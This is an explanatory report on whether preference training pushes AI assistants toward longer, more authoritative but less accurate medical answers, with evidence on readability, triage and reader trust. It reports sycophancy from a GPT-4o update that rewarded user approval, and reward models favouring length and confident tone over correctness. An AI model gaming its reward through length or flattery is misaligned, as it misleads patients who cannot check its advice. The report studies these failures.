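# Does preference training make AI assistants give longer, more authoritative and less accurate medical answers?

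## What exactly is the claim, and how are assistants trained on preferences?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Their developers train them first on enormous collections of text and later, in part, on judgements of which of two answers to the same question is better. This later stage is called preference training. Researchers worry that if the people who compare answers tend to favour long, fluent and confident ones, an assistant trained on their choices may learn to give longer and more confident answers whether or not the content justifies them. This is a particular concern in medicine because patients often cannot check an answer and may act on it soon after reading it.

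Suppose someone with toothache asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. One assistant gives a three-line answer. It says to take up to two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. It adds that paracetamol in cold remedies counts towards the eight, and that anyone who has liver disease, drinks heavily or weighs under 50 kg should ask a pharmacist first. Another assistant writes 300 words under four headings. It explains how the drug relieves pain, compares it with ibuprofen, and states in the same even tone that a healthy adult can safely take two tablets every four hours, or twelve a day. Twelve tablets contain 6 grams, 50% more than the usual limit, and a few days at that dose can injure the liver. To a rater who does not know the limit, the longer answer looks like a pharmacologist wrote it,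 while the short one looks hasty.

Many people could receive either answer. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the company's own figure of more than 300 million people worldwide asking health-related questions each week. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional.

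### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model. In pretraining, developers run a network over a vast amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust it to better predict the next token (a word or part of one). The model learns most of what it can state about drugs and diseases at this stage. But a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama, gave only Bush's name and dates in office.

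Much of that change comes from instruction fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token.

Preference training is easier for the people involved than writing example answers, because they only need to recognise a good answer. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater judges which is better. Each judgement between two answers is called a pairwise preference. The datasets have grown quickly. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the template for most later recipes, used roughly 10,000 example answers for fine-tuning and 33,000 prompts for comparisons, while Tülu 3 used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs.

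### How a comparison becomes a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two steps. Human raters cannot score every practice answer that a model writes during training, so developers first build a stand-in for them, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to put out a single number that estimates how much raters would like an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

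P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

A and B are two answers to the same question, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model's scores for the two answers are rA and rB, and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead and 88% when A is two points ahead. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula makes the choices that raters made as probable as possible, as *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains.

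The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. A rater who chose answer A because its dose was right leaves the same record as one who chose it because it looked thorough, so the reward model can only learn what the preferred answers have in common. Length is among the easiest features to learn, which is how reward models develop a length bias.

In the second step, the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert points out that the score usually covers the whole answer. In the paracetamol example, the fatal flaw is a couple of words among 300, and the procedure doesn't single them out. Training makes them more or less likely along with the headings and the comparison with ibuprofen.

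Developers subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how much training changes the assistant. The penalty is a constant, usually written β, multiplied by a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. In the exact best solution to this trade-off, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

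That solution shows how training can turn a modest preference among raters into a near-constant habit in an assistant. Suppose raters choose the long, wrong answer 65% of the time, which is a gap of 0.62 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer. With β at 1, the ideal trained assistant gives the long answer 65% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With β at 0.5 it does so 78% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 99.8%. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04 in their standard runs. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these figures are limits, not forecasts. The same arithmetic would amplify a preference for correct answers just as strongly.

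Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. If the best assistant is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), then an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the assistant to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that is the same for both answers and cancels when they are compared. Substituting this expression for rA and rB in the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to train the assistant directly on the comparisons, by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, although Lambert reports that reinforcement learning continues to win out. Both methods learn from the raters' comparisons, which reflect whatever swayed the raters.

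### What current assistants add

Developers now combine human comparisons with other training signals. A rubric reward scores an answer by how many criteria it meets on a weighted list. In medicine, physicians usually write the list. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, for instance against such a list or by picking the better of two. Developers also use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical result is right. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train about ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

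The weighting of these signals matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's tests before launch, including trials with real users, looked good, but the model became noticeably sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after launch. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode did not concern length or medicine, but it shows that rewarding user approval can distort a deployed assistant's behavior even when correctness is also rewarded.

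Less is public about how assistants are trained to answer health questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and flagged problems such as places where an answer may sound too confident. Their feedback becomes rubrics, like those in the company's HealthBench test. OpenAI presents the rubrics as a way to measure progress and does not say whether it also uses them as a training reward. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the classic RLHF method alone what a 2026 assistant learned to do when asked about dosing.

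### The links in the claim

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preferred, Not Safer* that an answer may win a comparison because it is more fluent, wordier, more confident or better formatted, not because it is safer or more accurate. This would make assistants less accurate only if each of four steps holds, and any of them could fail.

1. Length and tone sway readers. With the medical content held equal, a patient trusts the 300-word answer more than the three-line one.
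2. Raters therefore prefer such answers. This does not follow automatically, because raters are often not patients. A physician, or a contractor with written guidelines and a search engine, may look up the limit and choose the short answer.
3. Training amplifies the preference. How far it does so depends on β, on the reward model and on the other signals in the mix. A developer who deducts points for length, or checks answers against a reference, can break the chain at this point.
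4. Accuracy falls as a result. It need not. An assistant could become longer and surer of itself while its facts stay as good as before, or its answers could improve because the extra text contains warnings.

The last link is puzzling because preference training adds few medical facts and presumably removes few. Lambert thinks that, at least with lighter training recipes, the base model sets most of a model's potential and later training brings it out. If so, accuracy would most likely fall through a change in what the model writes. It might make more statements per answer, each of which could be wrong, or state a figure without qualification where it would previously have hedged or sent the reader to a pharmacist.

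The claim as a whole has three readings that are easy to confuse. The mildest is that long answers are no more accurate than short ones, so readers lose time and trust them too much but don't meet extra errors. This can be tested by checking whether accuracy rises with length. A stronger reading is that long answers are less accurate. Comparing long and short answers can easily mislead here, because difficult questions tend to draw long answers. A long reply about drug interactions, for example, may be wrong because drug interactions are difficult. The third reading is causal, that preference training makes assistants less accurate than they would otherwise have been. Testing it properly requires comparing the same model with and without that training, on the same questions.

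Whether longer answers are less accurate is a separate question from whether preference training reduces accuracy. An assistant's long answers could contain more errors than its short ones even if preference training had made both more accurate. Training could also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to length, for example by teaching an assistant to agree with a patient's mistaken guess.

### What counts as an accurate medical answer

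A usable definition of medical accuracy has to cover false statements, dangerous omissions and wrong advice about how urgently someone needs care. Checking only whether each statement is true can make short answers look more accurate than they are. For example, "Take some paracetamol" contains no false statement, but it could hurt somebody with liver disease.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. The benchmark counts an error when a system recommends an inappropriate action or omits an appropriate one. Depending on the model, systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.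 Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, had similar results. Across six models, average harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average harm from commission never exceeded 0.61. An LLM judge, Anthropic's Opus, produced those scores, and an Opus model was also one of the six tested, so the specialists' ratings in NOHARM deserve more weight. However, NOHARM's questions come from doctors and call for full management plans, which leave more room for omissions than a patient's question about tablets. Even so, these results make it unsafe to treat length as a fault in itself, because a shorter answer may leave out a warning.

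Urgency needs separate treatment because every statement in an answer can be true while the advice on when to seek help is wrong. Someone who has swallowed twelve paracetamol tablets today needs urgent medical advice even if they feel well. An answer that gives them the correct daily limit and suggests seeing how they feel tomorrow is dangerous. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 responses to clinician-written vignettes from the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it rated 52% of all emergencies as less urgent than they were, and told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure to seek evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

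Newer models did better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested them with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases differ too much for the drop from 52% to measure progress. The study also found over-triage, advice to seek more urgent care than the case called for, in 5% to 7% of all responses. Evaluations need to count this error too, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score if only missed emergencies were penalised.

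## How do length and reading level affect what patients understand?

An accurate answer helps patients only if they can understand it. Length and difficult language can both make an answer harder to understand, and they are easy to confuse because dense medical writing also tends to be long. But a long answer can be written in short, plain sentences, and even one sentence can contain too much jargon for most readers. Experiments with patients and lay readers suggest that difficult language reduces understanding more than length does, at least in short texts.

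### How researchers measure reading level

Studies of chatbot answers often estimate reading level with a formula instead of testing readers. The most popular formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, at least in the computational-linguistics papers on plain-language summaries that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) surveyed:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

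The result corresponds to a year of American schooling. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 14.2, about the second year of college. A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 5.6, or about sixth grade, which American children reach at 11 or 12. Shorter sentences account for about five of the nearly nine grades between these texts, and shorter words account for the rest.

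The formula doesn't account for total length, so a 40-word answer and a 4,000-word answer get the same grade if their average sentence length and average word length are the same.

The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health commonly recommend a sixth-grade level for patient material, according to *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, an August 2026 study of answers about postpartum depression. *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, a January 2026 study of answers about glaucoma, sets a looser standard of around eighth grade for public material. Both levels are low because many adults struggle to read health information, including about 40% in the UK, as Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*.

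Chatbots' default answers tend to be well above these levels. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses* (March 2026) covers questions that matter to teenagers and young adults who have had melanoma. On the first question, ChatGPT's answers averaged grade 12.6 and 539 words, Copilot's grade 11.8 and 345 words, and Gemini's grade 11.1 and 780 words. Gemini's answers were the longest but scored as the easiest to read. On the second question, ChatGPT's answers dropped to grade 9.1 at about the same length.

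*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (June 2026) reports similar results for cancer drugs. It uses the Flesch reading-ease score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. Copilot averaged 38.8, which is college level, and Gemini averaged 50.9, which is tenth- to twelfth-grade level. Both are below the minimum of 80 that the postpartum depression study sets for patients.

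Users can ask for a simpler answer. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a May 2026 review of 31 studies, found that language models consistently improve readability scores when asked to simplify text. But they often miss the requested grade level, especially the lowest ones, and GPT-4 was not consistently better than GPT-3.5 at reaching the requested level.

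### What the formulas leave out

"Take no more than eight tablets a day" and "Take no more than twelve tablets a day" have the same number of words and syllables, so they get the same reading level, about first grade. For the paracetamol tablets in the toothache example, the correct limit is eight a day, and twelve is an overdose.

The order of the sentences doesn't affect the grade either. Moving the dose limit from the first line to the last, below an account of how the drug relieves pain, would leave the score unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on whether that account is relevant to somebody with toothache. Familiar and unfamiliar words can score the same, as "kidney" and "renal" do, because both have two syllables. Nor does the grade measure the arithmetic a patient has to do. A patient with 500 mg tablets who reads that the limit is 4 grams a day has to work out that this means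 eight tablets.

Alabed and colleagues also point out that readability formulas give unstable scores for radiology reports, because abbreviations, numbers and unusual punctuation make it hard for software to tell where a sentence ends. Researchers designed and validated the formulas mainly for English. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's judgements of how much easier a rewritten text has become correlate only weakly with the change in its Flesch-Kincaid grade.

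Alabed and colleagues pooled 38 studies in which language models rewrote radiology reports for patients. The rewriting lowered the reading level by five or six grades. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the rewritten reports and 2.16 for the originals. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the reports, which can differ from how well they actually understood them.

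*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 50 lay readers understood six summaries of medical evidence and asked them to rate the summaries. Experts wrote the first three, and GPT-5.2 wrote the last three after each reader had asked a chatbot at least three questions. Readers scored higher on the GPT-5.2 summaries (9.83 points versus 9.03) and rated them better on all nine scales. However, readers who gave high ratings were no more likely to score well, and no correlation between ratings and comprehension exceeded 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experiment doesn't show what caused the higher scores, because the summaries differed in length, style and personalisation, and the GPT-5.2 ones always came last.

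Readers in an earlier experiment understood human-written health summaries better than those from language models, although they rated the two kinds about equally (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*).

### Shortening a text and simplifying it

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) found that patients understood a consent form no better or worse when it was 69% shorter. The form invited people with HIV to join START, a trial comparing early and deferred drug treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinical sites in 21 countries to use either the standard form (5,927 words, grade 10.3 reading level) or the concise one (1,821 words, grade 9.2). The concise form also had simpler sentences, less repetition, and more tables and bulleted lists.

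After signing, 4,229 people answered 16 questions about the trial. The median score was 13 with either form. The most important question was how researchers would decide who started treatment early, and 80.2% of those with the concise form correctly answered that it was by chance, against 82.0% of those with the standard form. After adjustment for differences between sites, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 4 points worse with the concise form to 5 points better. Fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7% against 19.2%), which was its one clear benefit.

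So the extra 4,100 words did not improve understanding. Smaller trials, with 44 to 317 people each, had mostly found no significant improvement from modified forms, although a few did.

Applying this directly to chatbots would be a mistake, because staff also explained START in person, for an hour or more at about half the sites. Patients could learn from that conversation what they had missed on paper, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer at home may have nobody to ask. Time to read may also matter. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86.0% of people answered the question about chance correctly, compared with 77.9% at other sites. The forms' reading levels differed by only about one grade, so the trial is a much better test of length than of reading level.

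Guidroz and colleagues at Google tested the opposite combination, more or less by accident, when they used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short passages while trying to keep all the information. The passages came from six fields, including biomedical research, law and finance. The 4,563 participants reported no background in the field they read about. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the original, the simplified version or both. Only some could look back at the text while answering multiple-choice questions.

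Across all fields, people who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original passages and 48.2% with the simplified ones. The gain was larger on the biomedical passages, at 14.6 percentage points (confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). People who had to answer from memory had about the same overall gain.

All five simplified biomedical passages are longer than the originals, by about 30% in total, so brevity cannot explain why readers understood them better. A passage about a lung disease, combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema, went from 90 words in four sentences to 115 words in seven. The simplified version replaces "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" with a description of damage to the lung tissue, and adds that emphysema damages the air sacs. The share of people who could say what happens to the lungs in this disease rose by 38 percentage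 points, the largest gain on any question in the study.

Radiology reports also tend to get longer when language models simplify them. Alabed and colleagues attribute this to the definitions, explanations and analogies the models add.

Together, the two large trials suggest that shorter sentences, plainer words and explained terms improve understanding, and that cutting words alone does little. Gemini changed the sentences, words and explanations together, so the Google study cannot separate their effects. Its passages were also only about a hundred words long. Guidroz and colleagues shortened them after finding in a pilot that longer texts could turn a comprehension test into a search for information. But a patient with a 780-word answer from Gemini does have to search. Extra words may help when they explain a term and hurt when they hide the one line the patient needs, and neither trial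 tested when the harm outweighs the benefit.

Gains from simplification also appear in documents that patients actually receive. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, from September 2026, readers answered 82.2% of questions correctly after ChatGPT's simplified versions and 62.2% after the originals. The results varied by type of document:

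| Document | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The gain for pathology reports was small enough to be due to chance. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) describes another study that found a clear improvement with GPT-4's versions of these reports, from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, but the review included no randomised trials. In a randomised study of discharge summaries, described in 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, Kumar and colleagues gave 553 adults four summaries chosen at random, two original and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language.

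These results complicate the criticism of raters for preferring long answers. If an answer is longer because it explains its terms, patients may understand it better.

But a text can become less accurate as it becomes easier to understand. One of Google's biomedical passages was about CAR T-cell therapy, a cancer treatment that uses the patient's own immune cells. The original gives a 9% response rate for solid tumours. Gemini's version gives the therapy "only a 9% success rate overall", which a reader could easily take to include blood cancers. Neither comprehension question on the passage covered this figure, so a reader could answer both correctly and still be misled. In the radiology studies, 7.2% of rewritten reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one.

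### Getting usable advice from a chatbot

In a comprehension experiment, researchers give participants a finished text. But a patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem, perhaps answer questions, and then decide which part of the reply to act on. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

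Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, and each group gave 600 responses in total.

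The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' performance when they were given the full case and when they got the details from a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole case | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
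| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants themselves did much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

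In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

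At least as much information failed to get from the models back to the users. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, but at most about a third of its users included one in their final answer. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

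Standard tests were poor predictors of this. In some scenarios, fewer than 20% of participants succeeded even though the models scored above 80% on medical-exam questions about the same conditions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The study shows that mentioning the correct diagnosis somewhere in a conversation is not enough to make the advice usable. The assistant also has to ask about missing symptoms and make clear which possible condition the patient should act on. The study cannot show whether long replies were part of the problem, because the researchers did not vary length. Participants may have missed the right condition because it was deep in a long message, because the model gave it no more emphasis than a wrong one, or because it seemed implausible. Shorter replies might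 have helped in the first case but not the others. The participants were also acting out a written case, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient read more or less carefully.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now more than two years old. None of the three was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Newer models could well do better at choosing the course of action, which the old ones got wrong almost half the time even when given the whole case. More medical knowledge would help much less with naming conditions, since the models already managed that in about 95% of cases on their own. Any large improvement there would have to come from better questions and clearer replies.

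## Do length and tone make wrong medical advice more convincing?

Readers may believe the overdose advice in the 300-word paracetamol answer because the answer is long and sounds confident. Experiments give some support to both explanations, but the evidence on length comes from questions outside medicine, and tone seems to matter mainly when the assistant states outright how sure or unsure it is.

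### When readers use length as a cue

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published experiments on whether the number of arguments alone persuades people. Students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed the exam might soon apply to them, while others believed it would not.

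In a study by Petty and Cacioppo, students who would never have to sit a proposed exam found nine arguments for it more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to sit it paid more attention to quality, so adding strong arguments made them more favorable and adding weak ones made them less so. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that people need both motivation and ability to evaluate an argument, and that those who lack either rely on simple cues, such as how much there is to read.

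It isn't clear how the 1984 experiments apply to patients. Like the students who faced the exam, someone with toothache has a good reason to care about the dose, but may not know enough to judge a claim about the liver. The experiments varied motivation but not knowledge, and they measured opinions about a policy rather than beliefs about a fact. A separate test is needed to find out whether length sways a motivated reader who cannot check the facts.

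### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran the most informative test so far, although it was not about medicine. They showed 301 US adults 40 questions each, on academic subjects, such as physics and history, or trivia. Each question came with a language model's answer, usually with an explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

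Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence and the model's. To measure it, they first worked out how far each kind of confidence was from the truth. They sorted the estimates into confidence bands, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. For example, if readers are 95% sure of ten answers and six are right, the error in that band is 0.35.

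A reader can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of them are right, but has no idea which ones to doubt. So the researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

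| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Telling right from wrong | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Telling right from wrong | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
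| GPT-4o mini | Telling right from wrong | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities separated right from wrong fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, most of the readers' calibration error was overconfidence.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that differed in length and in stated confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some responses had no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and how sure the model was. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length. Across the three models combined, the data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raise confidence more than short ones as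 they would be if both had the same effect. But readers did not get better at spotting errors, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare answer, which is moderate evidence of no effect.

The evidence that stated confidence affects trust was stronger. Readers trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure". For each comparison, the data from each model alone favoured a difference by more than 100 to 1. The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content as well. GPT-3.5 ended one short, hesitant explanation by endorsing a different option from the one it was supposed to explain. But the bare answers avoid most of this problem, and a follow-up with 81 people, in which the models reworded existing explanations, gave similar results.

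The last column of the table shows the results when wording matches the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers begin with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence. Readers became better calibrated and better at spotting errors, but their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they had little knowledge of their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. Patients are better placed in one respect, because they can ask a pharmacist once they know that an answer is doubtful.

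The long explanations in this experiment also contained more reasons, and no answers were padded with filler. The result may therefore show that people respond to reasoning, or the appearance of it, more than to word count.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people are more likely to accept an answer when it comes with an explanation. They began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

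In the main preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Most of the questions were not medical. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

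Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. These are only three examples, but they suggest that a longer answer can protect a reader, because it contains more text that a false claim might contradict. The 300-word paracetamol answer has no such contradiction. Two tablets every four hours is twelve a day, so a reader who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

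*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

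| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations, which argued for the answer, raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 4. They conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with one-sided explanations).

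These results also count against the idea that length itself persuades. The full reasoning was much longer than its summary, yet people accepted wrong answers about as often with it as with no explanation. They accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments on both sides. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

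People might also miss more errors in long explanations than in medium-length ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, again not about medicine. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers had planted a false conclusion in seven of them. Participants caught the error 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

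This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap (36% to 71% for medium answers, 17% to 49% for long ones). Friedman and colleagues also used different questions at each length, so each figure for wrong answers is based on only two or three questions. One error that was easy to spot could have produced the whole advantage for medium-length answers.

### How well people recognise wrong medical advice

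In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers. The researchers then chose 30 of its high-accuracy answers, 30 of its low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors, and showed them to 300 people over three experiments. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

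In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the small differences in the AI's favour could be due to chance. Length does not explain this, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference. Clear writing may have raised the AI's ratings. Participants said they understood its answers better, and some of the doctors' replies were clipped or full of typing errors.

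GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the share of its answers that the physicians rated poorly (44%) is not a reliable estimate for current assistants. The result about readers could still hold, because it concerns how people judge fluent but wrong answers. However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of the advice that people trusted may have been debatable rather than wrong.

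The third experiment tested the effect of authority more directly by randomly telling participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help. The doctor label increased trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones.

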